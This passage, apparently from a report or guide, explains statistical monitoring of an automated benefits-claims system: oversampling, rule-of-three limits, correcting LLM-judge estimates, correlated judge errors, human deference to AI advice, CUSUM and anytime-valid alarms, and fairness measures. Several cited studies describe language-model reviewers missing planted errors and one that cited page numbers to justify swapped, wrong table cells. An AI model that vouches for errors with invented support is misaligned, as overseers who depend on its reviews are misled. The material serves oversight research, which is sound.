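A random sample of all decisions consists mostly of approvals, so an agency can learn little about denials from it. But reviewing such a sample is the only plan here that gives the agency any information about wrong payments. An agency that intends to review only denials should set aside a few hundred reviews for approvals.

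Reviewing only denials cuts the margin to about half a point, but just 100 of the cases come from the minority-language segment. With 100 cases, an 8% error rate has a margin of 5.3 points, so the agency couldn't tell it from 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a test at the 5% level, the clerks need

n = [(1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96) + 0.84 × √(0.08 × 0.92)) / 0.04]² ≈ 234

cases from the segment. This treats the 4% as known exactly, which is nearly true when thousands of other reviews support it.

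The agency can get those cases by oversampling, which means reviewing a larger share of a small group than of everyone else. Suppose clerks review 500 of the segment's 3,000 denials and 4,500 of the other 147,000, and find 40 and 176 wrong. The raw total, 216 out of 5,000, gives an error rate of 4.3%, which is too high because the sample overrepresents the segment. The agency can correct this with inverse-probability weights, as it did for the randomised exceptions. Each case counts for 6 denials in the segment (3,000/500) and 32.7 elsewhere (147,000/4,500). The weighted total is 240 + 5,749 = 5,989 wrong denials, or 4.0%. The margin for all denials barely changes, and the segment's own margin falls to 2.4 points.

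Clerks can use confidence scores in the same way to choose which decisions to review. In the agency's calibration table, 16.5% of denials scoring below 0.95 were wrong, compared with 0.9% of those above. If clerks split their reviews equally between the two bands, they find more than twice as many errors as they would in a random sample of denials, and they estimate the error rate more precisely.

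Putting too many of the reviews below 0.95 makes the estimate less precise. With 4,900 reviews below that level and only 100 above it, each error found in the upper band would stand for 1,200 denials, and in about two months out of five the clerks would find no errors there. The margin of error would grow to about 1.5 points, wider than with a random sample of all decisions.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested such designs on six datasets. In importance sampling, cases with higher risk scores are more likely to be selected, and the analyst weights the results to correct for this. Their combined method divides the cases into groups (strata) and applies importance sampling within each. The table gives the squared error of a simple random sample divided by that of each design, so 2 means that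 a random sample would need twice as many reviews to match the design's squared error.

| Dataset | Error rate | Reviews | Stratified | Importance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

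On the proprietary data, 500 reviews under the combined design were worth about 3,200 random ones. The gains were largest where errors were rarest. On the breast cancer data, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling because the risk score was a poor guide to the errors. On another set of digits, importance sampling alone did better than the combined design, scoring 3.44 against 2.20.

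### What a clean sample proves

Some errors are so rare that a sample may contain none. Suppose clerks review 5,000 of a month's million decisions, chosen at random, and find no severe error, such as cutting off all support to a family that qualifies for it. If a share p of decisions has such an error, the chance of finding none in n reviews is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n, a result called the rule of three. Here 3/5,000 is 0.06%, so at 95% confidence there could still be up to about 600 severe errors that month. If there were 100 each month, the clerks would find none in about 61% of months.

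*Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses the rule to decide when an organisation can stop reviewing a task. Anyone who says a task needs no review should have about 3/q clean reviews of it, where q is the error rate below which skipping review is acceptable. If the agency could accept 10 severe errors per million decisions, it would need 300,000 clean reviews, or five years of its clerks' work.

The rule also assumes that clerks recognise every severe error they read. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to 1,200 per million. Pooling a year of clean samples would lower the limit to 50 per million, but only if neither the system nor the claims changed in that year.

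### Automated reviewers

An automated reviewer is a model used instead of a person to grade another system's decisions. It can read all million decisions, so its natural use is finding rare errors. Suppose 100 of the decisions contain a severe error, and the reviewer flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe error | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No severe error | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
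| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than one flag in 100 marks a severe error, and there are twice as many flags as the clerks can check. Even so, if they check 5,000 of the flags at random, they will find about 45 severe errors, whereas a random sample of decisions would turn up only one every two months. Reducing the false-flag rate to 0.1% would shorten the list to about 1,090 flags, which the clerks could finish with time to spare.

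A 90% detection rate is optimistic for hard material. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test with 357 errors planted in scientific papers. On the astrophysics papers, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer caught 40.7% of the errors and the best system caught about 71%. Two open-weight reviewers trained for machine-learning papers caught under 3% of the errors even in that field. Rates also varied by type of error. One set-up of GPT-5.5 found 22% of one type and 80% of another. An agency therefore needs a separate detection rate for each kind of mistake it cares about.

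A reviewer can also give convincing reasons for passing an error. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers put deliberate mistakes into a table of facts taken from research papers, then had a language model check it. The model passed nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also passed 40 cells whose contents the researchers had swapped, and cited page numbers to support them.

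Reviewers check less when they expect few errors. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages*, 30% of drafts were defective. When the instructions gave the rate as 3%, reviewers looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, but when the instructions gave the true rate, they looked something up in every review. They corrected the draft's wrong figure in all 20 reviews where they looked up a line that exposed it, and all 16 errors that got through came from reviews where they never looked at such a line. The agency could log which documents its reviewer opens, and not count a verdict as a review if the reviewer didn't open the payslip.

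### Correcting an automated estimate

The share of decisions that an automated reviewer flags can differ greatly from the true error rate. In the severe-error example, the reviewer flags 1% of decisions, a hundred times the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that such a reviewer overstates a system's accuracy when the true accuracy is low and understates it when it is high. For example, a reviewer that passes 30% of wrong decisions and rejects 10% of right ones gives too high an estimate when true accuracy is below 75% and too low an estimate when it is above. It would report 87.6% accuracy for a system that is right 96% of the time.

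Their correction is the formula for surrogate labels again, e = (r − f) / (s − f), with r as the share of all decisions that the reviewer flags, s as its share of the wrong ones and f as its share of the right ones. People have to measure s and f by checking m_w wrong and m_r right decisions. If the reviewer grades n decisions, the variance of the corrected rate is about

[r(1 − r)/n + e² × s(1 − s)/m_w + (1 − e)² × f(1 − f)/m_r] / (s − f)²

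Grading more decisions shrinks only the first term, not the uncertainty from the human checks. For rare errors, that uncertainty is far larger than the number being estimated. If people measured the 1% false-flag rate on 2,000 correct decisions, the corrected count of severe errors would have a margin of error of about 4,900 per million, when the true number is 100 per million. Reviewers can use the flags to find cases of such rare errors to check, but not to count them.

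For common errors, the agency can measure the reviewer's excess directly. Suppose the automated reviewer marks 6.0% of all 150,000 denials as wrong, and clerks then recheck a random 2,000 of those denials.

| | Clerks: wrong | Clerks: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer: wrong | 70 | 52 | 122 |
| Automated reviewer: right | 10 | 1,868 | 1,878 |
| Total | 80 | 1,920 | 2,000 |

The automated reviewer marked 42 more denials as wrong than the clerks did, an excess of 2.1 points. Subtracting this from 6.0% gives 3.9%, or about 5,850 wrong denials. AI researchers call the method prediction-powered inference, or PPI. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, points out that survey statisticians have used the same formula since the 1970s:

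estimate = average automated grade over all cases + average of (human grade − automated grade) over the checked cases

The estimate is right on average, however bad the automated reviewer is, as long as the cases that humans check are a random sample. Its precision depends on how often the automated and human grades disagree. Here the margin of error is 0.77 points, compared with 0.86 if the agency used only the 2,000 human grades.

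A refined version gives the automated grades only as much weight as they deserve:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (automated rate overall − automated rate in the sample)

With the best weight here, λ = 0.57, the estimate is still 3.9%, but the margin falls to 0.62 points. Clerks working alone would need about 3,860 reviews to match that, so the automated reviewer saves nearly half the human reviews, which is close to the most it can save. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no correction can cut the human labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more capable than the system it grades. The agency can reduce the number of human reviews slightly further by checking more of the cases where the automated grades are least reliable. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), this reduced the number by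 up to 12.9%.

Applying the same correction to every group can make their error rates look different when they are the same. Suppose 3.9% of denials are wrong in both language groups, but the automated reviewer marks 5.9% of majority-language denials and 10.9% of minority-language denials as wrong, perhaps because it processes the minority language poorly. Subtracting the pooled excess of 2.1 points leaves 3.8% and 8.8%. Mozer shows that collecting more labels doesn't reduce this kind of bias. The agency has to correct each group separately, and a random sample of 2,000 denials would include only about 40 from the minority-language group, so it would have to oversample that group here too.

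Reusing an old correction is risky. Lee and colleagues argue that theirs stays valid when the mix of right and wrong decisions changes, as it might after a storm, because s and f describe the reviewer. But s and f can also depend on the system under review. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had the model Mistral Large grade two other models' answers to biology questions. The difference s − f was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. Because the formula divides by s − f, small errors in s or f have a large effect when the difference is small. In one comparison that used the same correction for both models, the better model was ranked lower, with high apparent confidence. An agency that replaces version 4.2 of its claims model with 4.3 therefore needs newly checked cases before it can use the automated reviewer to judge which version is better.

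### Errors that reviewers share with the system

Missed errors stay off the clerks' list even if a correction fixes the rate. The errors most likely to be missing are those the reviewer would have made itself.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Models used as judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially related models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same one.

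*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) is the closest test to the agency's case. It compared classifier-like models, which return only probabilities, with three language models on work that people had already graded. When the classifier Jev was wrong and most confident, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same vendors made the same mistakes. Some of these mistakes may be differences in grading convention, since the models graded more strictly than people did on most of the rating scales. Even so, an agency that asks a language model to review its most confident denials should expect it to uphold many of the wrong ones.

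Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. If k judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. Kohli had nine models from seven families label sentence pairs for which 100 people had already given answers. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence would predict fewer than one, and their unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel. Human raters were more independent, worth between 4.0 and 5.8 judges on the three datasets. Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so these figures probably exaggerate the problem for clear-cut rules.

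Newer models still make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Adding five weaker open-weight models to a panel of six leading ones raised its equivalent from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. However, the enlarged panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the original three, so a more independent panel is not always more accurate.

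Using the same inputs also leads the model and the reviewer to make the same errors, as with the misread payslip. The agency would probably gain more by giving its reviewer the original document than by paying for a second model.

### How well people review

The margins of error for the agency's samples assume that clerks are always right. If clerks are right 90% of the time, they will flag 90% of the wrong denials and 10% of the right ones. They would report an error rate of 0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.10 = 13.2%, more than three times the true 4%. If the agency counts a denial as wrong only when two clerks independently flag it, the reported rate is 0.04 × 0.81 + 0.96 × 0.01 = 4.2%. But this halves the number of cases they can review, and the two clerks may make the same mistakes.

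How often reviewers agree depends heavily on the question. Rao and Callison-Burch found that, across six sets of graded essays, answers and dialogues, an individual rater chose the same level as the average of the other raters between 51% and 73% of the time. In *TensorBound* (2026), a study of software faults, two reviewers with a written codebook independently gave the same yes-or-no answer on all 264 reports in the final selection. Earlier rounds had removed the doubtful reports, so this is close to the best case. Reviewers should reach similar agreement on whether an income exceeds a limit, but probably not on whether a claimant "made reasonable efforts" to find work.

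*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an assistant for people who check whether court cases meet the legal requirements for a ruling against a defendant who hasn't responded. The assistant cut the time per requirement by over 25% and raised accuracy by 6%. A similar time saving would let the agency's clerks check about 6,700 cases in the hours that 5,000 now take.

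Reviewers may wrongly defer to the AI system. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI system's suggested rating. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

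Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) deferred to the AI system's advice far less often. They estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample before they saw the advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%, they gave up a correct judgment for a wrong one, and in 29 they replaced a wrong judgment with a correct one. Time pressure did not change the 7% rate but made the resulting errors larger. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but making their own estimates first is a plausible reason for the pathologists' lower rate.

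The agency can copy that order of work by having clerks decide each sampled claim before they see the system's decision. Showing them the decision without saying that a machine made it is unlikely to be enough, because a study by Gaube and colleagues found that wrong advice lowered accuracy whatever source people were told it came from.

Clerks also need to be able to disagree with the system easily. In an experiment with 2,784 people, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants corrected an AI system's wrong suggestions less often when doing so took extra effort. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), reviewers may also hold back because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to be right. If clerks must justify each overturned denial in writing but can uphold one with a click, the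 sample will understate the error rate.

Human review does not reliably prevent unequal treatment either. In an experiment by the EU Policy Lab (2025), hiring and banking professionals from Italy and Germany followed advice from a discriminatory AI system as often as advice from a fair one.

### Estimating what every check misses

The agency can estimate how many errors both clerks and automated reviewers miss by adding known errors to the stream of claims. It takes 200 old claims whose right answers it knows, turns them into wrong denials, and adds them to the stream with the letters and payments blocked. If its checks catch 150, their detection rate is 75%. If they also find 3,000 real wrong denials that month, the estimated total is 3,000 / 0.75 = 4,000, including 1,000 that the checks missed.

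This estimate is too low if planted errors are easier to find than real ones. They often are, because people plant the kinds of error they already know about. In the agency's case there are actually 6,000 wrong denials, so the checks catch only half of them. *Counting the Bandages* also warns that planted defects can overstate detection. Its planned comparison with natural errors failed because the model it tested made none in 140 drafts. Planting subtle errors as well as blatant ones reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

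Another method needs no planted errors, only two detectors that examine the same decisions. Suppose clerks confirm 2,000 wrong denials after flags from the automated reviewer and 1,200 after a comparison with tax records, with 400 on both lists. The tax comparison found 400 of the automated reviewer's 2,000, or 20%. If it also finds 20% of all wrong denials, its 1,200 imply a total of 6,000. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025) attributes this estimate to the mathematician George Pólya, who applied it to two proofreaders:

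total ≈ a × b / c

where a and b are the numbers that each detector finds and c is the number that both find. Together the agency's two detectors have found 2,800 different errors, so about 3,200 remain.

The formula assumes that the detectors are independent, meaning that an error found by one is just as likely as any other error to be found by the second. Usually some errors are easy for both to find, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If 800 errors had been on both lists, the formula would give only 3,000. The estimate can also be too high if the detectors tend to find different kinds of error. For example, if successful appeals served as one detector, but the people who appeal rarely had the kind of claim that the automated reviewer flags, the overlap would be too small.

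The formula can be tested on an experiment in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), in which Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reviewed documents and code containing 150 planted errors. They found 56 and 64 errors respectively, with 35 in common. The formula gives a total of 56 × 64 / 35 ≈ 102, which would mean that about 17 errors escaped both models, but 65 did. The estimate was too low because the models found 35 of the same errors, while independent reviewers would have found about 24. The counts are approximate because they come from automated matching that nobody checked by hand, but an underestimate is what one would expect from models that tend to miss the same errors. For two AI reviewers, the estimate is best read as a minimum.

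The agency can avoid the independence assumption by sampling the decisions that no check flagged. In *TensorBound*, people reread 600 reports that an initial filter had excluded and found four that it should have kept. Suppose 140,000 of the agency's denials have no flag, and clerks review a random 1,000 of them and find 23 wrong. That 2.3% error rate implies about 3,200 missed errors, with a range of roughly 1,900 to 4,500. The estimate still includes only errors that a clerk can recognise from the available evidence.

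## Telling a real change from noise

Suppose the clerks spend all 5,000 monthly reviews on denials chosen at random. Even if 4% of all denials are wrong every month, the sample might contain 190 wrong denials in May and 212 in June. The error rate they report would stay between about 3.5% and 4.5% in 19 months out of 20. A manager who sees 3.8% followed by 4.2% can't tell whether the system has got worse. The agency needs to set a rule in advance for which changes to act on.

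### Alarms on inputs, outputs and errors

| Alarm on | Example | Delay | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The share of claims filed online rises from 40% to 55% | Hours | The agency receives different claims, or its software reads them differently |
| Outputs | The denial rate rises from 15% to 18% | Hours | The system decides differently, rightly or wrongly |
| Measured errors | Clerks find 250 wrong denials instead of 200 | Weeks | Decisions have got worse, if the clerks judge as they did before |

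A change in inputs need not affect accuracy, since people who file online may have claims that are just as easy to decide. Accuracy can also fall while inputs and outputs look the same. If parliament amends the eligibility rules and the system keeps applying the old ones, only the error rate changes, and nobody can calculate it from unlabelled data without further assumptions.

Alarms on inputs and outputs are also very sensitive, because they use every claim. With a million claims a month, the standard error of the denial rate is 0.036 percentage points. A move from 15.0% to 15.1% is 2.8 standard errors, which would be significant in most tests, though few managers would act on it. In *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service*, Yang (2026) ran an input test on artificial data that had not changed, and 5% to 8.5% of checks gave a false alarm. At one check a day, that would mean 18 to 31 false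 alarms a year.

An alarm on measured errors works only if the measured cases include the ones that go wrong. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) simulates a company that releases changes to a language-model system immediately if they score well enough on an offline test, and tries less clear-cut changes on some of its users first. In the simulated failure, good test scores stop predicting good results. Monitoring only the user trials detected this in 1.7% of runs, while checking real outcomes for 40% of the released changes detected it in 96%.

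### Setting the baseline and the threshold

The agency compares each new month's error rate with a baseline error rate. A single month makes a poor baseline because its standard error is 0.28 points, and the difference between two months has a standard error of 0.39. Using a year's 60,000 reviews reduces the baseline's standard error to 0.08. The reviews should come from one version of the system and from clerks who worked under the same instructions.

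A baseline that moves with the data can hide a slow decline. If the error rate rises by 0.1 points a month, it goes from 4.0% to 5.2% in a year, but each month's rate is only 0.2 points above the average of the previous three months, which is less than one standard error. A fixed baseline avoids this problem, but *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) cites work suggesting that a fixed baseline may not suit groups of agents that learn or drift in use.

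The size of change that should trigger action depends on what the errors cost. Attendees at NIST's workshops wanted "deviation thresholds" for this purpose, according to Rao and colleagues. A position paper from 2025, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, offers two forms. One test raises an alarm if

M₀ − M₁ > τ

where M₀ is performance before release, M₁ is performance now and τ is the largest drop that the operator will tolerate. The other compares M₁ with a fixed minimum, whatever the system achieved before.

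If the agency tolerates a rise of half a percentage point, it accepts up to 750 more wrong denials a month. It would then need about 11,000 reviews, which would take just over two months, for an 80% chance of showing that a rate of 5% is above the tolerated 4.5%. A rise to 4.3% should not trigger the alarm.

### The cost of looking every month

Suppose instead that the agency wants to detect any rise above 4%. In a normal month it expects 200 wrong denials in the sample, with a standard deviation of 13.9. A test at the 5% level raises an alarm at 223 or more. If the true rate rises to 5%, the expected count is 250, and the test has a 96% chance of detecting the change in the first month. If the rate rises only to 4.3%, the expected count is 215, about one standard deviation above normal, and the chance is 30%.

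Mistakes by the clerks make changes harder to see. If the clerks are right 90% of the time, a rise from 4% to 5% appears as a rise from 13.2% to 14.0%. That is a change of 1.7 standard errors, compared with 3.6 if the clerks made no mistakes.

When nothing has changed, the test still gives a false alarm in one month out of 20. Over twelve independent monthly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

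1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46

and over 52 weekly tests it is 93%. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that ordinary confidence intervals are valid only at a sample size chosen beforehand, so they fail when someone keeps looking and stops at an interesting result. Some purpose-built software has the same weakness. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) gives the example of ADWIN, a drift detector that limits false alarms within one window of data but not over the whole stream.

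The simplest remedy is a stricter limit. If the agency set the limit at three standard deviations, it would act on 242 or more wrong denials and would get a false alarm about once in 47 years. It would still detect a rise to 5% after 1.4 months on average. But a rise to 4.3% would take about 29 months to detect, and at 450 extra wrong denials a month, about 13,000 more people would have been wrongly denied by then.

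### Adding up small differences

Most of that delay arises because the test forgets each month's result before the next. The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, carries the evidence forward:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the number of wrong denials in month t, and the sum starts at zero. The agency subtracts an allowance k each month, so that normal months pull the sum down, and raises an alarm when S_t exceeds h. A common choice for k is halfway between the normal count and the count the agency wants to detect, or about 208 for counts of 200 and 215. In this invented series, h is 40 and the true rate rises to 4.3% in April.

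| Month | Wrong denials | Minus k | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 196 | −12 | 0 |
| February | 211 | +3 | 3 |
| March | 203 | −5 | 0 |
| April | 219 | +11 | 11 |
| May | 208 | 0 | 11 |
| June | 226 | +18 | 29 |
| July | 212 | +4 | 33 |
| August | 221 | +13 | 46 (alarm) |

No month comes near 242. June exceeds 223, but July's figure would have reassured anyone checking one month at a time. A higher h gives fewer false alarms but longer delays, as these approximate averages show.

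| h | One false alarm every | Delay after a rise to 4.3% | Extra wrong denials by then | Delay after a rise to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 years | 3.4 months | 1,500 | 1.1 months |
| 40 | 12 years | 6.2 months | 2,800 | 1.5 months |
| 60 | 64 years | 9.0 months | 4,000 | 2.0 months |

Each step up in the threshold h adds about three months to the delay for the small rise but makes false alarms five or six times rarer. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) gives the general rule that delay grows at most in proportion to the threshold. With h at 60, the chart gives fewer false alarms than the single-month limit of 242 and finds the small rise in less than a third of the time, but it takes slightly longer to find the large one. The documentation of SAS, a statistics software company, describes choosing h and k from such averages, which statisticians call average run lengths.

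The same advantage appears in real data outside AI. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) found that, in escalator maintenance records, a CUSUM gave enough evidence for an alarm by the 16th observation, while a chart of single values never detected the change.

A threshold that suits one population may fail in another. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, used a CUSUM on artificial patient data to monitor the gap in error rates between two insurance groups. Across 48 runs, raising the threshold from four standard deviations to eight cut false alarms from 59 to 11. It also reduced detections from 41 to 38 and increased their average delay from about 1,800 patients to 3,400. At the middle setting, all 27 false alarms came from one of three simulated cohorts, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. An agency that copied its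 threshold from a neighbouring region might therefore get many false alarms or miss real changes.

### Tests that permit constant looking

A CUSUM will give a false alarm eventually. An anytime-valid test limits the chance that it ever will, however often staff inspect the data. One version works like a bet against the statement that the error rate is at most 4%. The analyst starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it each month by

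(0.043 / 0.04)ˣ × (0.957 / 0.96)⁵⁰⁰⁰⁻ˣ

where x is the number of wrong denials. This is how many times more probable the month's result is at a rate of 4.3% than at 4%. A month with 200 wrong denials multiplies the stake by 0.57, one with 215 by 1.77 and one with 250 by 25.

If the true rate is 4% or lower, the stake doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. With α at 5%, the agency raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20.

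In the invented series, the stake is 0.40 after March and 15.9 after August, so this test would not yet have raised an alarm when the CUSUM does. The CUSUM with h at 40 also requires roughly a twentyfold growth in evidence, but it measures that growth from the lowest point reached so far. This test has no such reset, so a long good record slows detection. After a year with exactly 200 wrong denials a month, the stake would have fallen to 0.0012, and a rise to 4.3% would take about 18 months to detect instead of six.

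Analysts can restart the test regularly, but this weakens the guarantee. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) applied both kinds of test to models that predict which US mortgages borrowers will pay off early. A test that started once had at most a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm. A rule that started a new test each month and combined the results guaranteed only that the average time to a false alarm would be at least 20 months.

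Xu also separated two faults that need different repairs. If more borrowers repay early than predicted but the scores still relate to repayment as before, the lender can adjust the predicted level. If that relation has weakened, someone has to review the model. In data from 2016 to 2025, the level alarm went off for both a model that Xu retrained every year and one left unchanged. The single-start test of the relation raised no alarm for either model, but the restarted rule signalled a weakening in the unchanged one in April 2018.

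The guarantee holds only if the data meet the test's assumptions. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) used an anytime-valid alarm to correct forecasting models on five real data streams, including electricity use and road traffic. The alarm assumes that the order of the scores carries no information. It went off in at most 1 of 60 runs on artificial scores that met this condition, but in all 135 runs on the real streams, where the guarantee would have allowed about seven.

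Some of those alarms may reflect real changes. But the alarm also went off in all 60 runs on artificial data without drift, because the forecasting software kept adjusting itself, which made its scores depend on earlier ones. The agency's random samples avoid much of this problem, but a seasonal peak in difficult claims would still set off its alarm, since the error rate really would be above 4%.

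Labels from a model can somewhat shorten the delay in detecting a harmful change. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) used prediction-powered inference to combine one human label per step with 15 labels from a model. They raised an alarm when the average error since launch was reliably above a limit, set at the baseline plus a tolerance. For a language model that answered questions, the average passed this limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 using human labels alone.

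An average since launch also reacts slowly after a good start. If the agency's rate were 4% for a year and then rose to 5%, the average would take another year to reach 4.5%.

### Formal tests or a dashboard

The position paper on clinical AI argues that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with tests that have known error rates. It cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after release. That figure comes from a search for prospective studies in the public approval documents of 692 devices, so manufacturers may do more monitoring than the search could find. Even so, the low share suggests that buyers can't assume a tool has a surveillance plan.

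*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* recommends testing first for a change in the data and then, if there is one, for a loss of performance. An agency whose first step tested only the inputs would miss the change in the eligibility rules. Many of the tests the paper lists, such as the t-test, keep their stated error rate for only one planned comparison, so an operator who repeats them monthly needs one of the corrections above. The proposal covers only predictive models, not language models, whose varying outputs would, according to the paper, cause further difficulties. The paper gives good reasons not to let a model update itself continuously instead: the updates can follow noise, and auditors no longer have a fixed version to examine.

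Simple dashboards have advantages. They cost little, and people don't need statistical training to notice a denial rate jumping from 15% to 30% overnight. In Han and Qu's experiments, on the three datasets where isolated bad data did the most harm, a fixed cut-off that ignored extreme values limited the damage better than the full anytime-valid system did.

People see patterns in a plain line chart even when the changes are noise. Xu redrew which loans borrowers paid off each month while keeping the relation between scores and repayment fixed. This alone reproduced 78% of the monthly variance in the retrained model's AUROC between 2004 and 2015 (interval 57% to 100%). A team that investigated every dip would have spent much of its time on chance and changes in the mix of loans. For many deployers, a dashboard with control limits and a CUSUM for the error rate is probably enough, and a spreadsheet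 can calculate both.

### Acting on an alarm

An alarm is useful only if someone is responsible for responding to it. Rao and colleagues report that one attendee at NIST's workshops said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". The deployer has to act first because it controls whether the system stays in use, though the developer may be the only one able to repair the model. Within the agency, one named manager should have the authority to stop automatic denials without waiting for a committee, and a deputy should have it when that manager is away.

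| Response | In the claims case | Cost if the alarm was false |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Clerks reread the month's 250 wrong denials and sort them by cause | About 20 hours of work |
| Restrict | Clerks decide every denial that depends on a scanned income | Fewer reviews left for the random sample |
| Roll back | The agency returns to the previous model version | Loss of whatever the new version improved |
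| Stop | The system continues to approve claims but denies none | Up to 150,000 claims a month wait for a clerk |

An investigation should start by checking how errors are measured, because new instructions to the clerks can raise the error count even when the system hasn't changed. Rolling back to the previous version helps only if an update caused the fault. It wouldn't help after a change in the law, because the previous version would apply the old rules too.

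The agency can set a higher alarm threshold for more disruptive responses. It could investigate when the CUSUM passes 20, since a false alarm every two years would take little staff time, and restrict the system when it passes 60. For severe errors, it shouldn't wait for a trend. If the system cuts off all support to a family that qualifies, one confirmed case is reason enough to hold similar denials until someone finds the cause. Once Article 26 of the EU's AI Act applies, the agency may also have a legal duty to suspend use.

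Automatic responses to alarms need particular care because they can make errors worse. In Han and Qu's study, each alarm made the software adapt more strongly to new data. During one disturbance in a weather stream, this made a forecasting model's error about 12 times as large as without the alarm system. Holding a letter for a day is a safer automatic response than retraining the model, because the agency can release the letter if the alarm was false.

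After a repair, the agency should reset the sum to zero and collect a new baseline for the new version. The repair does not help people whose claims the system wrongly denied before the alarm, so the agency has to find and reopen those claims separately. With h at 40 and a rise to 4.3%, there are about 2,800 more such people than usual.

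## Comparing outcomes across segments

An alarm on the overall error rate can miss a fault that affects only one group of claimants. Suppose the share of wrong denials in the minority-language segment doubles from 8% to 16%. That adds 240 wrong denials a month, but the segment accounts for only 2% of all denials, so the overall rate rises from 4% to just under 4.2%. In the clerks' random sample of 5,000, the expected count rises from 200 to 208, which is the allowance that the agency's CUSUM subtracts each month. The agency would notice the fault much sooner if it calculated a rate for each segment.

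### Choosing the measure

The approval rate is the share of claims the system pays. The wrong-denial rate is the share of denials that are wrong. The error rate among the eligible is the share of payable claims the system denies. In this invented example, three regions each send in 1,000 claims, and every approval is correct.

| Region | Denied | Wrongly denied | Approval rate | Wrong-denial rate | Error among the eligible |
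|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 100 | 10 | 90% | 10% | 1.1% |
| South | 500 | 50 | 50% | 10% | 9.1% |
| East | 100 | 50 | 90% | 50% | 5.3% |

North and South have the same wrong-denial rate, but an eligible claimant is eight times as likely to be denied in South as in North. North and East have the same approval rate, but half of East's denials are wrong.

Trained models can show conflicts between fairness measures that are just as large. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) trained a model to predict who earns over $50,000 while giving men and women similar rates of positive predictions. Those rates differed by only 0.4 percentage points overall, but by 32 points among people who really earned that much.

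An operator usually can't make all the measures equal at once. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, cites a 2017 proof by Chouldechova that several of them conflict whenever the groups have different base rates, except under narrow conditions. In the claims case,

wrong-denial rate = f(1 − u) / [f(1 − u) + t × u]

where u is the share of claims that are unpayable, f is the error rate among the eligible and t is the share of unpayable claims that the system denies. Suppose f is 1% and t is 100% in two groups. If 10% of claims are unpayable in one group, 8.3% of its denials are wrong. If 40% are unpayable in the other, only 1.5% are.

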